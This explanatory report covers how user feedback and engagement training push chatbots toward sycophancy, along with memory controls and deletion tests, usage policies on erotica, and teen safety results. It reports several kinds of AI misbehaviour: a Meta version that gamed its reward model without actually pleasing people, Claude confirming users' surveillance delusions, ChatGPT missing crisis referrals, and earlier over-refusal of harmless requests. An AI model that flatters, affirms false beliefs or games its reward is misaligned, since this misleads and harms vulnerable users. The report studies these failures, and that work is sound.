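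The chatbot could target people only because its context window described them. In a commercial product, notes stored in memory could supply similar descriptions. A note that someone relies heavily on the chatbot's advice might help a badly trained model identify a user it can exploit. Williams and colleagues mention memory as a possible way for this to happen, but didn't test it.

### What Meta learned from its users' reactions

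Meta tried to predict whether users would continue the conversation, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. It kept only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up, which were the most reliable. In a small study, both tended to agree with the preference reward model about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues found several biases that made these predictions unsafe to use as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

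People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained on these ratings can therefore learn to associate flattery with approval, which Nie and colleagues compare to the GPT-4o episode. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the concrete answer that followed, so the predictions favoured long answers even where a short question would have been more useful.

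The share of positive ratings also varied with the type of conversation, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer. It could also rely too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

When Meta chose prompts for the chatbot to practise on, it first tried those whose answers had the lowest average scores, assuming these were the hardest. But long conversations generally scored lower, and this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. Meta then switched to prompts whose possible answers varied most in score.

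A chatbot can also pick up habits from its training conversations, even when those habits don't affect its reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot imitating earlier turns in the training conversations. If it picks up insults or pet names in the same way, correcting the reward model alone would not be enough to prevent them.

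V12 was the clearest failure. The company's reward model rated V12's answers above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, while the figure for successful versions was usually between 50 and 65%. On conversations collected inside Meta, V12's figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, how often people used the characters hardly changed (+0.05%), and total engagement among those who used them fell by 2.9%.

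V12 had become better at scoring well on the reward model without becoming more engaging to people. Meta responded by aiming for win rates of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a warning. The paper doesn't attribute the failure to the thumbs-up predictions, so V12 is better evidence of the danger of optimizing too heavily for any reward model than of a flaw specific to ratings.

Because of V12 and the biases, Meta decided to use predicted reactions only to rank answers, and not in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot would have kept adjusting its answers to improve the predictions. Models write several answers to a real user's message, and the predicted reactions help select the best one. If that answer is good enough, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate.

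Ranking is safer, but user reactions still influence the weights. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and the ranking always puts flattering answers first. If the system picks the top-ranked of four answers, it will pick a flattering one 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). This is a worst case, since Meta combined predicted reactions with other scores and mixed the selected answers with other training data.

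Meta also adopted this rule to protect engagement, the goal of the process. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% among people who used the characters. The extra use may come partly from better conversations and partly from people who find it hard to stop. Meta tracked refusals, preachiness and emojis, but the metrics Nie and colleagues list don't include sycophancy, dependence or well-being.

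### Approval for conversations that may mislead

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 compares user ratings with the potential for harm more directly. Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of potential disempowerment, in which a chat could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the severity of each.

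Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

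In many of the worst cases, the user and Claude built a false belief together. A user would say they suspected surveillance, Claude would reply with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user would treat the reply as proof and add to the story.

As mentioned earlier, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential at above-average rates. This finding comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions and held for all three kinds of potential disempowerment.

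The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of the first two kinds of harm. Still, it suggests that users can rate a harmful conversation poorly when they recognise the harm but highly when they don't.

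Users choose whether to give these ratings, so the rated conversations may differ from ordinary use. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so some people who had long, personal conversations may have been grateful for other parts of them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. The subject of the conversation is less likely to explain the pattern, because the researchers found it across subjects.

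The researchers also tested an existing preference model instead of training a chatbot on the ratings. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially increase it.

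That is better than one would expect from the users' ratings, but the preference model still gave little protection on these prompts. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would affect everyday conversations.

### Reasons to keep using feedback

User feedback also reveals faults that developers miss. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta found from user conversations that its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. After targeted training, such failures fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. Over the 15 versions, mistaken refusals of harmless requests in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. These improvements also relied on annotators and engineers, but without real conversations Meta might not have known what to fix.

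Even without user ratings, training would still push models to agree with users. When Yang and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in the training data of three open models, the four highest-scoring datasets for each model consisted of example answers rather than preference data.

Automatic judges can introduce the bias too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that de-emphasised those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

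Collecting ratings more carefully may help, since the preference for agreeing with mistaken moral claims was strong in Chatbot Arena but absent in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and separately checking cases where the user is wrong. But the two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and raters, so copying one feature of Community Alignment might not reproduce the result.

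Another option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. To apply it, a developer must identify which messages contain a false belief. That is feasible for arithmetic but much harder when a user describes a quarrel with an absent partner. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy left by earlier training.

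Developers could also ask for ratings later, when people know how the advice turned out. A user who regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote could then say so. But a user who still believed their colleagues were spying on them would probably still give the chatbot a thumbs-up a month later.

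## Memory controls and their limits

Users can't remove their ratings from a trained model, but they have more control over what a product stores about them. Some memory settings stop the product from saving notes about the user, some stop it from adding saved notes to the prompt, and others delete notes or the chats they came from. A user who changes only one of these settings may find that an unwanted topic comes back.

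### What each setting does

Turning off memory stops ChatGPT from personalizing answers but does not delete old chats. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, according to OpenAI. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can use limited context from earlier chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing notes but stops Claude from using or adding to them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. Chats held during a pause stay out of memory after it ends. Searching old chats is a separate setting, so Claude may still quote an old conversation to someone on a paid plan who has turned off only memory.

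Editing a note changes every later chat that uses it. ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it refer to a subject less often but deletes nothing.

In both products, users have to delete a saved note and the chat it came from separately. Deleting a Gemini chat stops personalization based on that chat, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). But deleting information in a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

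Chatbots don't form notes from temporary chats. Companies differ in whether they let these chats use existing notes and in how long they keep a copy of the chat, as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's notice explain.

| | ChatGPT, temporary | Claude, incognito | Gemini, temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses existing memory | Yes, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" | No, but it follows the preferences in the user's profile | Google's notice doesn't specify |
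| Adds to memory | No | No | No |
| Company keeps a copy | Up to 30 days | 30 days, or longer for some organisations | 72 hours |
| Company trains on it | No | No | No |

If a user saves a temporary ChatGPT chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and can be used for memory and training. Claude doesn't allow this conversion. VentureBeat quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who called 30 days a minimum, so the period in the table may not be the maximum.

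Claude also lets people turn memory off for a single chat. That chat adds nothing to memory, but it stays in the history, and Claude can still find it when searching from another chat.

The boundaries of project memory differ between products. ChatGPT's project-only memory prevents chats inside and outside a project from referencing each other. When Anthropic introduced project memory for Claude in 2025, it described the boundaries as a safety guardrail for sensitive conversations. In Claude's current version, chats in a project also use the user's general memory, and chats outside can use what Claude learned in the project. A user who wants full separation has to turn off "Use account memory" for that project.

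Claude normally leaves sensitive topics out of its memory. Users can opt in to saving them, and Claude then displays a notice each time it saves one. Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever memory is on, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory can include such information if the user shares it.

### Defaults, parents and moving to another service

Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, although VentureBeat described it in 2025 as opt-in. It is also on by default for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while in older ones it stays off until the member turns it on.

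Gemini's memory of past chats is also on by default, including in Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. When the feature launched elsewhere in August 2025, 9to5Google (2025) reported that the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland would follow within weeks, but it didn't reach Britain until April 2026. Google's privacy notice gives consent as the legal basis for Memory under EU and UK law, which is hard to reconcile with a setting that is on by default, unless the app asks for consent separately.

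Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can turn off the use of saved memories. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the setting as on by default, though this may differ in some regions. The teenager can't change the setting while the accounts are linked, but can unlink them at any time, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent. Turning the setting off doesn't delete existing memories, and the parent can't read the teenager's chats to find out whether memory is causing a problem.

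People can also copy their memories to another service. To move to Gemini, users can give their old chatbot a prompt supplied by Google, then paste the resulting summary of themselves into Gemini. They can also upload a file of old chats. Neither method deletes the original information. Google treats imported material like other Gemini activity and may train on it.

Importing chat history into a new chatbot can also bring over a pattern the user hoped to leave behind. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations in an export and lets the user remove them before uploading it. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) welcomes the tool but notes that it requires installing Python and reviewing conversations one at a time. The paper also warns that an export is a readable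 record of everything the person has told the chatbot, which could be dangerous at a checkpoint in a conflict zone.

### Stopping a role-play from coming back

Suppose an adult user has acted out a sexual story with ChatGPT over several evenings. ChatGPT now uses the character's pet name when asked for help with a tax form, and the user wants this to stop.

The quickest step is to select "Don't mention this again" or tell ChatGPT the same thing. This may solve the immediate problem, but the chats and notes remain, and ChatGPT could save the instruction as a note that mentions the role-play.

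To remove the source, the user should delete any saved note that came from the story. The note may look harmless, such as "Likes to be called darling", so searching the list for sexual words could miss it. The user should also correct the memory summary. The role-play may still be in memory even if the summary doesn't mention it, because OpenAI says the summary can leave out details that are "unsuitable" for it.

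Next, the user has to delete the chats, including archived ones, because ChatGPT could otherwise draw on them again. A character description may also remain in a file in the user's Library or in their custom instructions. The user can then ask an ordinary question in a new chat and check the "Sources" below the answer, which can show the chats or notes that contributed, though not always all of them. The changes can take time to reach the whole system.

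The next table compares what happens to each trace in the three main products. The retention periods come from OpenAI's memory page and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice.

| Trace | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | User deletes it; OpenAI erases it within 30 days, with exceptions | User deletes it; Anthropic erases it within 30 days, with exceptions | User deletes it, or Google does after 18 months by default |
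| Saved note | User deletes it separately; a log may remain for 30 days | User deletes the topic separately | User deletes the saved instruction separately |
| Summary | User corrects it and deletes the chats behind it | Current version has topics instead | User edits it or deletes the chats behind it |
| Copy kept for safety or review | Longer than 30 days if security or law requires it | Up to 2 years if software flags the chat as breaking the rules | Up to 3 years if a human has reviewed the chat |
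| Trained model | No user setting removes it | No user setting removes it | No user setting removes it |

Claude may have no note to delete, because the role-play would probably count as sensitive or break Anthropic's usage policy. The old chat matters more because Claude can search for it. If Anthropic's software flags the chat, the company may also keep the resulting safety scores for up to seven years.

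Complaining about the role-play can lead the company to keep a copy of it for longer. If a user presses thumbs-down on an unwanted sexual reply, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. When a user submits feedback to Google, it can collect their last 24 hours of chats, even if they have turned off activity saving, and may keep them for three years.

Courts can also delay deletion. In its dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI said it was challenging an order to keep deleted chats but complying with it in the meantime.

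The user can change a setting to stop future training on their chats. Anthropic also excludes deleted chats from future training, but doesn't remove them from training already in progress or from finished models. One person's role-play is very unlikely to have changed a model noticeably, so keeping chats out of training matters more for privacy than for stopping the habit. To stop ChatGPT from returning to the story, the user mainly needs to remove the notes, summary entries and chats that it can still use.

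### Hidden memories and incomplete deletion

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how well the settings work. In June and July 2026, the researchers created free accounts for two invented people and mentioned about 83 personal details in ordinary conversations with five chatbots. They then deleted the chats, kept the memory, and checked how many details they could still find.

| Chatbot | Listed in memory settings | Revealed by "What do you remember about me?" | Revealed by a question about each detail |
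|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

Asking about each detail revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the details than the settings did. Gemini and Copilot raise this average because their settings listed none of the details. Claude's settings listed as much as specific questions revealed, while ChatGPT's omitted nearly half of what the researchers could recover. Asking a chatbot what it remembers was usually a poor check.

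The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked about the details again. ChatGPT gave the right detail in 26.7% of answers, compared with 35.0% when they had deleted only the chats. Copilot's rate hardly changed, going from 24.8% to 23.8%. Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%.

These results cast doubt on whether deletion works in ChatGPT and Copilot, but they don't show that the information was permanent. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days for some deletions, so a test after two days may have been too early. The rates are also unstable because the test used only two invented people. In other accounts, where the details came from pasted text, Copilot's rate after deletion was only 1.9%. Some correct answers could also have been guesses, although the researchers chose unusual details to make this unlikely. Anthropic has redesigned Claude's memory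 since the test.

Even a complete list of saved memories would not show everything the model infers from them. If a user deletes "Enjoys being dominated in role-play" but keeps notes about the character, the pet name and the late-night chats, the model may draw the same conclusion again. A user who edits a note knows what the model will read, but may not be able to predict what it will conclude.

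There seem to be no published figures on how many people open these settings. Most may well not, since ChatGPT wrote 96% of the saved notes in one audit without being asked, so many users had no particular reason to look for them. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people often had an incomplete idea of what chatbots remember and were surprised by what they found. Some people interviewed about ChatGPT for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) said they protected themselves by withholding or disguising information, or by not using memory at all.

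### Anthropic's tests before release

A provider can also look for harmful effects before users encounter them. When Anthropic extended Claude's memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, it said it had tested the feature on sensitive topics related to well-being. According to *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025), the company examined whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude over-accommodating or help people bypass its safeguards. Anthropic found weaknesses in some of Claude's answers and says it changed how memory works in response.

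These are the right questions, and they closely match entrenchment, sycophancy and weakened refusals. But the announcement gives no test questions, failure rates or comparison with memory turned off, and it doesn't describe the faults or the adjustments. Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious the problems were or how much of them remained.

Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* reported that Anthropic had tested memory "to confirm" that it wouldn't cause these problems. But Anthropic itself acknowledged finding problems and never claimed to have eliminated them. The tests also predate the current design of Claude's memory, for which Anthropic's help page mentions safeguards and evaluations but gives no results.

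### People who want to keep the pattern

Memory settings work best for someone who has noticed a problem and wants to change it. A person in a manic episode may value a chatbot that remembers the special mission they believe they have, and a compulsive user may not want to lose a character they have spent months developing. Some users will carry the chatbot's behaviour into new chats themselves, like the participant in the study of delusions who kept pasting in a chatbot's personality, and a button that exports memory would make this easier.

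The case for letting users decide whether a chatbot keeps intimate memories is still strong. Someone who enjoys a harmless private story may want to continue it, and someone who has described a bereavement or an illness may not want to explain it again every week. Memory can also help someone cut back, for instance by recording that they want to avoid sexual role-play after midnight. A provider that deleted intimate memories by default would protect some people but take away something useful from others.

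People also seem to judge how well a chatbot protects them separately from how much it can help them. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports a survey in which participants considered using chatbots for emotional support. They felt less protected by a memory switch than by the ability to delete conversations, and were less willing to use a chatbot with the switch. But they expected both chatbots to be about equally helpful, and 114 participants who valued continuity recognised that memory could make the support better informed.

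About a third of the participants in the same survey said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, made deeper and more honest disclosure possible. This usually helps someone seeking support, but better controls could also lead people to have more intimate conversations with chatbots, including people for whom those conversations are becoming a problem. The survey measured expectations, so it can't show how often this happens.

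### Expiry, narrower notes and asking first

Notes could expire unless renewed. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, gives an example of why this might help. He had asked a chatbot to simulate some investments for fun. Almost six months later, while he was planning real investments, it told him how much one of the fake stocks had gained. Anthropic already deletes memories that haven't been updated within a set period, but only for organisations that set one. Gemini users can have their chats deleted automatically after three months instead of 18.

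The best evidence for letting memories expire is indirect. In the experiment with simulated office assistants, a design that kept only recent messages had fewer memory-related failures than designs that searched the whole history. But expiry would do little about a habit that is still active. If someone returns to the same role-play every week, each session can renew the saved memory, so the memories the person is trying to escape may last longest.

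Another option is to limit each note to the situation it came from. The note "In the pirate story, speaks as a jealous captain" is less likely to affect a tax question than "Likes jealous, controlling partners". In the tests of permission notes, narrow wording helped only slightly, because models also applied narrow notes too broadly. A program that withheld the pirate note outside that story would protect better, as separate project memory does.

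Products could also ask users before saving a memory. Claude's opt-in for sensitive topics is close to this, but Anthropic has published no evidence that it reduces unwanted notes. People may learn to dismiss such notices without reading them, and someone absorbed in a role-play may readily agree to save it.

Xu and colleagues tested a way to make that choice in advance. They collected 179 cases in which 146 American users had wanted a chatbot to forget something, and sorted them into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences and stigmatised or taboo activities. They then built FENCE, a program in which users choose categories that the chatbot should not remember. When a later conversation falls into one of these categories, the chatbot can use the information during that conversation, but FENCE keeps it out of memory unless the user makes an exception.

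Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting notes afterwards. They found FENCE easier to use and more trustworthy, and it gave them a clearer idea of what the system would remember. All of them had previously wanted a chatbot to forget something, so they were receptive. The study also didn't test whether FENCE changed anyone's habits.

A rule set in advance could be particularly useful to the person with the unwanted role-play, who could exclude sexual content when calm and not have to decide again late at night. But FENCE also lets people make exceptions, and someone who badly wants the character back could make one. Delaying each exception by a day might help, though it would annoy users who had simply changed their minds.

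## Usage policies on sexual and other harmful content

A provider can also forbid sexual role-play from the start, which would leave the user no traces to delete. Providers set such limits through usage policies, behaviour specifications and filters. A usage policy lists what users and businesses may not do with the product, and a behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. Filters then block some of the prohibited content that the model still writes. OpenAI's behaviour specification is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. These layers can conflict, which is why it has been hard to tell whether ChatGPT allows erotica.

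### How the rules fit together

Policies usually begin with bans that apply to all users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans harassment, sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, weapons development, and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It also bans real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and getting round safeguards. Under this last ban, a user who tricks ChatGPT into finishing a love scene breaks the policy whatever the scene contains.

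Other rules depend on age. OpenAI forbids exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, promoting unhealthy diets to them, and sexual or violent role-play by minors. In October 2026 it added restrictions for teenagers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that people whom ChatGPT classifies as teenagers will get less information about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. OpenAI also announced violence safeguards for all users. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company promised a Community Safety Report in 2027.

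Context matters too. The Model Spec of February 2025 sorted difficult content into three groups:

- **Prohibited:** sexual content involving minors. The model may not even translate or summarise such text for a user who supplies it.
- **Restricted:** dangerous technical information and sensitive personal data. The model may translate or summarise what the user supplies, but not provide it afresh.
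- **Sensitive:** erotica and gore. The model may write these in appropriate contexts, such as fiction.

A model usually can't verify the context a user gives, as in the example of the crime novelist. Providers don't accept fiction as a justification for sexual content involving children. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), bans sexualizing minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay" and defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of local law.

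Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company writes its usage policy. Its staff consider physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy. Outside experts on subjects such as child safety and terrorism then test the model with difficult prompts, and Anthropic revises the policy and the training in response. It also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, so that Claude could talk about self-harm instead of refusing.

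Businesses that build on a model can change some of its behaviour. The Model Spec gives OpenAI's rules the highest priority, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. A sex education service could therefore ask for franker answers, and a homework app could turn off romantic content, but neither could permit sexual content about children. OpenAI can also grant approved partners exceptions to some bans. Anthropic adds conditions for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and legal advice, according to ConductAtlas.

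This arrangement leaves much of the work of protecting children to other companies. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes developers responsible for ensuring their users obey the law. In March 2026, OpenAI gave developers teen safety policies written as prompts. These cover graphic sexual and violent content, romantic or violent role-play, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered the policies as a starting point and that they do not reflect all of its internal safeguards.

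### Where companies differ

Companies disagree most about consensual erotica for adults. OpenAI's usage policy has no clause against it, but the company filters it out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for two models released that August, describes an extra safeguard "intended to prevent graphic erotic content from reaching users".

An early Anthropic policy banned descriptions of sexual acts and fetishes, along with "erotic chats", and the September 2025 version kept the ban. The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans content made for sexual gratification but allows for artistic and educational exceptions. The January 2025 *Acceptable Use Policy* of xAI, the company behind Grok, contains no general ban on erotica.

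| Policy | Erotica for adults | Sexual content involving minors | Self-harm and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not banned, but ChatGPT filters graphic text | Banned | Bans promoting or assisting either |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Banned | Banned, including in fiction | Bans encouraging either |
| Google, December 2024 | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Bans facilitating either |
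| xAI, January 2025 | Not banned, except pornographic likenesses of real people | Banned | Bans promoting serious harm to human life |

Character.AI has banned pornographic content for all ages, although many of its most popular characters are romantic partners. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A published policy is therefore weak evidence of what a company trains its models to do.

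### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's early guidelines banned all sexual content. The Model Spec of February 2025 relaxed this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported at the time that the company was considering a mode for adults. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the new wording: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". That October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, a step that OpenAI told Fortune (2025) was based on the February change. Users expected the feature in December.

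OpenAI did not release the adult content option as planned. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on the company's forum, one user complained about ChatGPT replies stating that it would never allow explicit content. A model's description of its maker's plans is unreliable, but the user was right that the product did not match the policy. By September 2026, after repeated delays, the option had no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the old restrictions still applied.

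Altman defended adult mode on grounds of autonomy. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films. Much of the evidence on users' motives supports him, since it points to fantasy far more than to a wish to hurt anyone. Crude refusals also do harm. Character.AI's filters interrupted kisses, and a filter that reacts to sexual words may turn away someone trying to describe an assault.

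The case against adult mode partly concerns what keeps people talking to chatbots. In 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic worries more about romantic relationships with a chatbot than about erotica, because the relationships could leave users vulnerable to the company. The chat logs of people with delusions weakly support this concern, since they show a link between romantic messages and longer conversations.

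If Askell is right, a filter on graphic text targets the lesser problem. It would block an explicit short story while allowing months of affectionate messages from a character who says it misses the user. OpenAI's usage policy forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities but has no specific rule about romance between adults and chatbots.

OpenAI's commercial interests make its judgement harder to trust. Two months before the announcement, an interviewer asked Altman for a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. Altman said that some short-term choices would "juice growth", then replied that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Allowing erotic stories doesn't strictly contradict that answer, because a story is not an avatar. But a company that judges new versions partly by how much people use them, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update, could easily mistake dependence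 for satisfaction.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, argued against erotic role-play with chatbots, even for adults. That is a broad restriction to base on the present evidence, which shows serious trouble for some users but no harm to most. A narrower proposal would allow written erotica, but chatbots would not be designed to encourage romantic attachment, and usage would not count as a measure of success. OpenAI would still need to know which users are adults.

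### Two ways to get an age wrong

OpenAI estimates users' ages instead of checking everyone's documents. Its model uses the account's age, hours of activity, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the user's stated age. It can misclassify a teenager as an adult or an adult as a teenager, and a stricter setting reduces the first error but increases the second.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them are teenagers. These figures are invented.

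| Setting | Teenagers treated as adults | Adults treated as teenagers | Adults' share of people in teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 33% |
| Strict | 3 of 100 | 135 of 900 (15%) | 58% |

The strict setting protects seven more teenagers and restricts 90 more adults. The model would then classify 97% of teenagers and 85% of adults correctly, but most people in teen mode would still be adults because adults outnumber teenagers.

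OpenAI promised in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) to apply the teen experience when it isn't confident of someone's age, and to let adults prove their age. Proving it usually requires showing a face or an identity document, which is a drawback for someone who wants to discuss a sexual problem privately.

The harm from misjudging a user's age also depends on how the company responds. Anthropic requires Claude users to be 18, and *Anthropic Enforces Age Policy, Locking Out Under-18 Users* reports that the company has begun to lock accounts when conversations suggest that the user is younger. An adult mistaken for a minor may therefore lose access to Claude, whereas OpenAI would give them a more restricted chatbot.

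With age prediction, what someone types over several weeks can change the rules a chatbot applies in all their later chats. Correcting a saved memory wouldn't necessarily change the age estimate.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It is a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT switches on for accounts that seem to belong to teenagers. A "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that teenagers are enrolled automatically and see more frequent reminders to take a break.

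The restrictions cover relationships as well as sex. With teenagers, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, call itself a friend, or suggest that it has feelings or consciousness. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. These rules address Askell's concern much more directly than the filter for adults does, but they could prevent a 17-year-old from role-playing an ordinary sword fight.

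Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Both parent and teenager must first agree to link their accounts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute, which belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some funding from AI companies, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person. The institute rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

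Age prediction failed in these tests too. Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days, even after the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers' hours and habits may have looked adult, which would make the accounts harder to classify than a real teenager's. But OpenAI had promised the teen experience whenever it was unsure of a user's age, and a user saying they are 13 should raise some doubt.

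Alerts to parents seemed to depend on the account's history. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) gives two examples from the same tests. A tester posing as a 13-year-old wrote about wanting to cut herself more deeply and continued for 15 minutes. Another spent half an hour on the subject and mentioned making "a plan to end it". Neither conversation triggered an alert to the linked parent account. The institute received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for a pattern may reduce false alarms, but it could miss a teenager in a sudden crisis.

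The institute concluded that some protections got worse with teen mode, but this is less certain. It ran the first round of tests in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, so the new models could have caused some of the change.

### Lower scores for GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI's own tests for under-18s show better results on sexual content, at least for the August models. The scores below are the proportion of answers that met OpenAI's standards for teenagers.

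| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |

OpenAI chose difficult cases, so a score of 0.810 doesn't mean that a fifth of teenagers' ordinary chats about food go wrong.

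GPT-6 Luna, which followed in October, reportedly scored 0.904 on sexual content. At face value, the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%, but the comparison may not be fair. The August card lists these tests under "Disallowed Content", whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists them under "Safe Completions". If OpenAI changed what counts as a good answer, the same behaviour could receive a lower score. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

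Luna's decline may be partly due to chance. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences among the August results, even though the eating disorder score had risen by more than 17 points, which would be surprising unless the test was small. With 50 cases, Luna's drop would mean about five failures instead of one, which could easily happen by chance. A larger test would make the decline more convincing, and OpenAI could settle the matter by running both models on the same cases and publishing the number of cases.

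A decline in Luna would matter more than one in a model for paying customers, because teenagers are probably more likely to use free accounts. In August, OpenAI made Luna the default model for free users and Sol the default for subscribers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its more capable model, applies age limits more consistently, but that doesn't help a teenager whose account uses Luna.

### Character.AI

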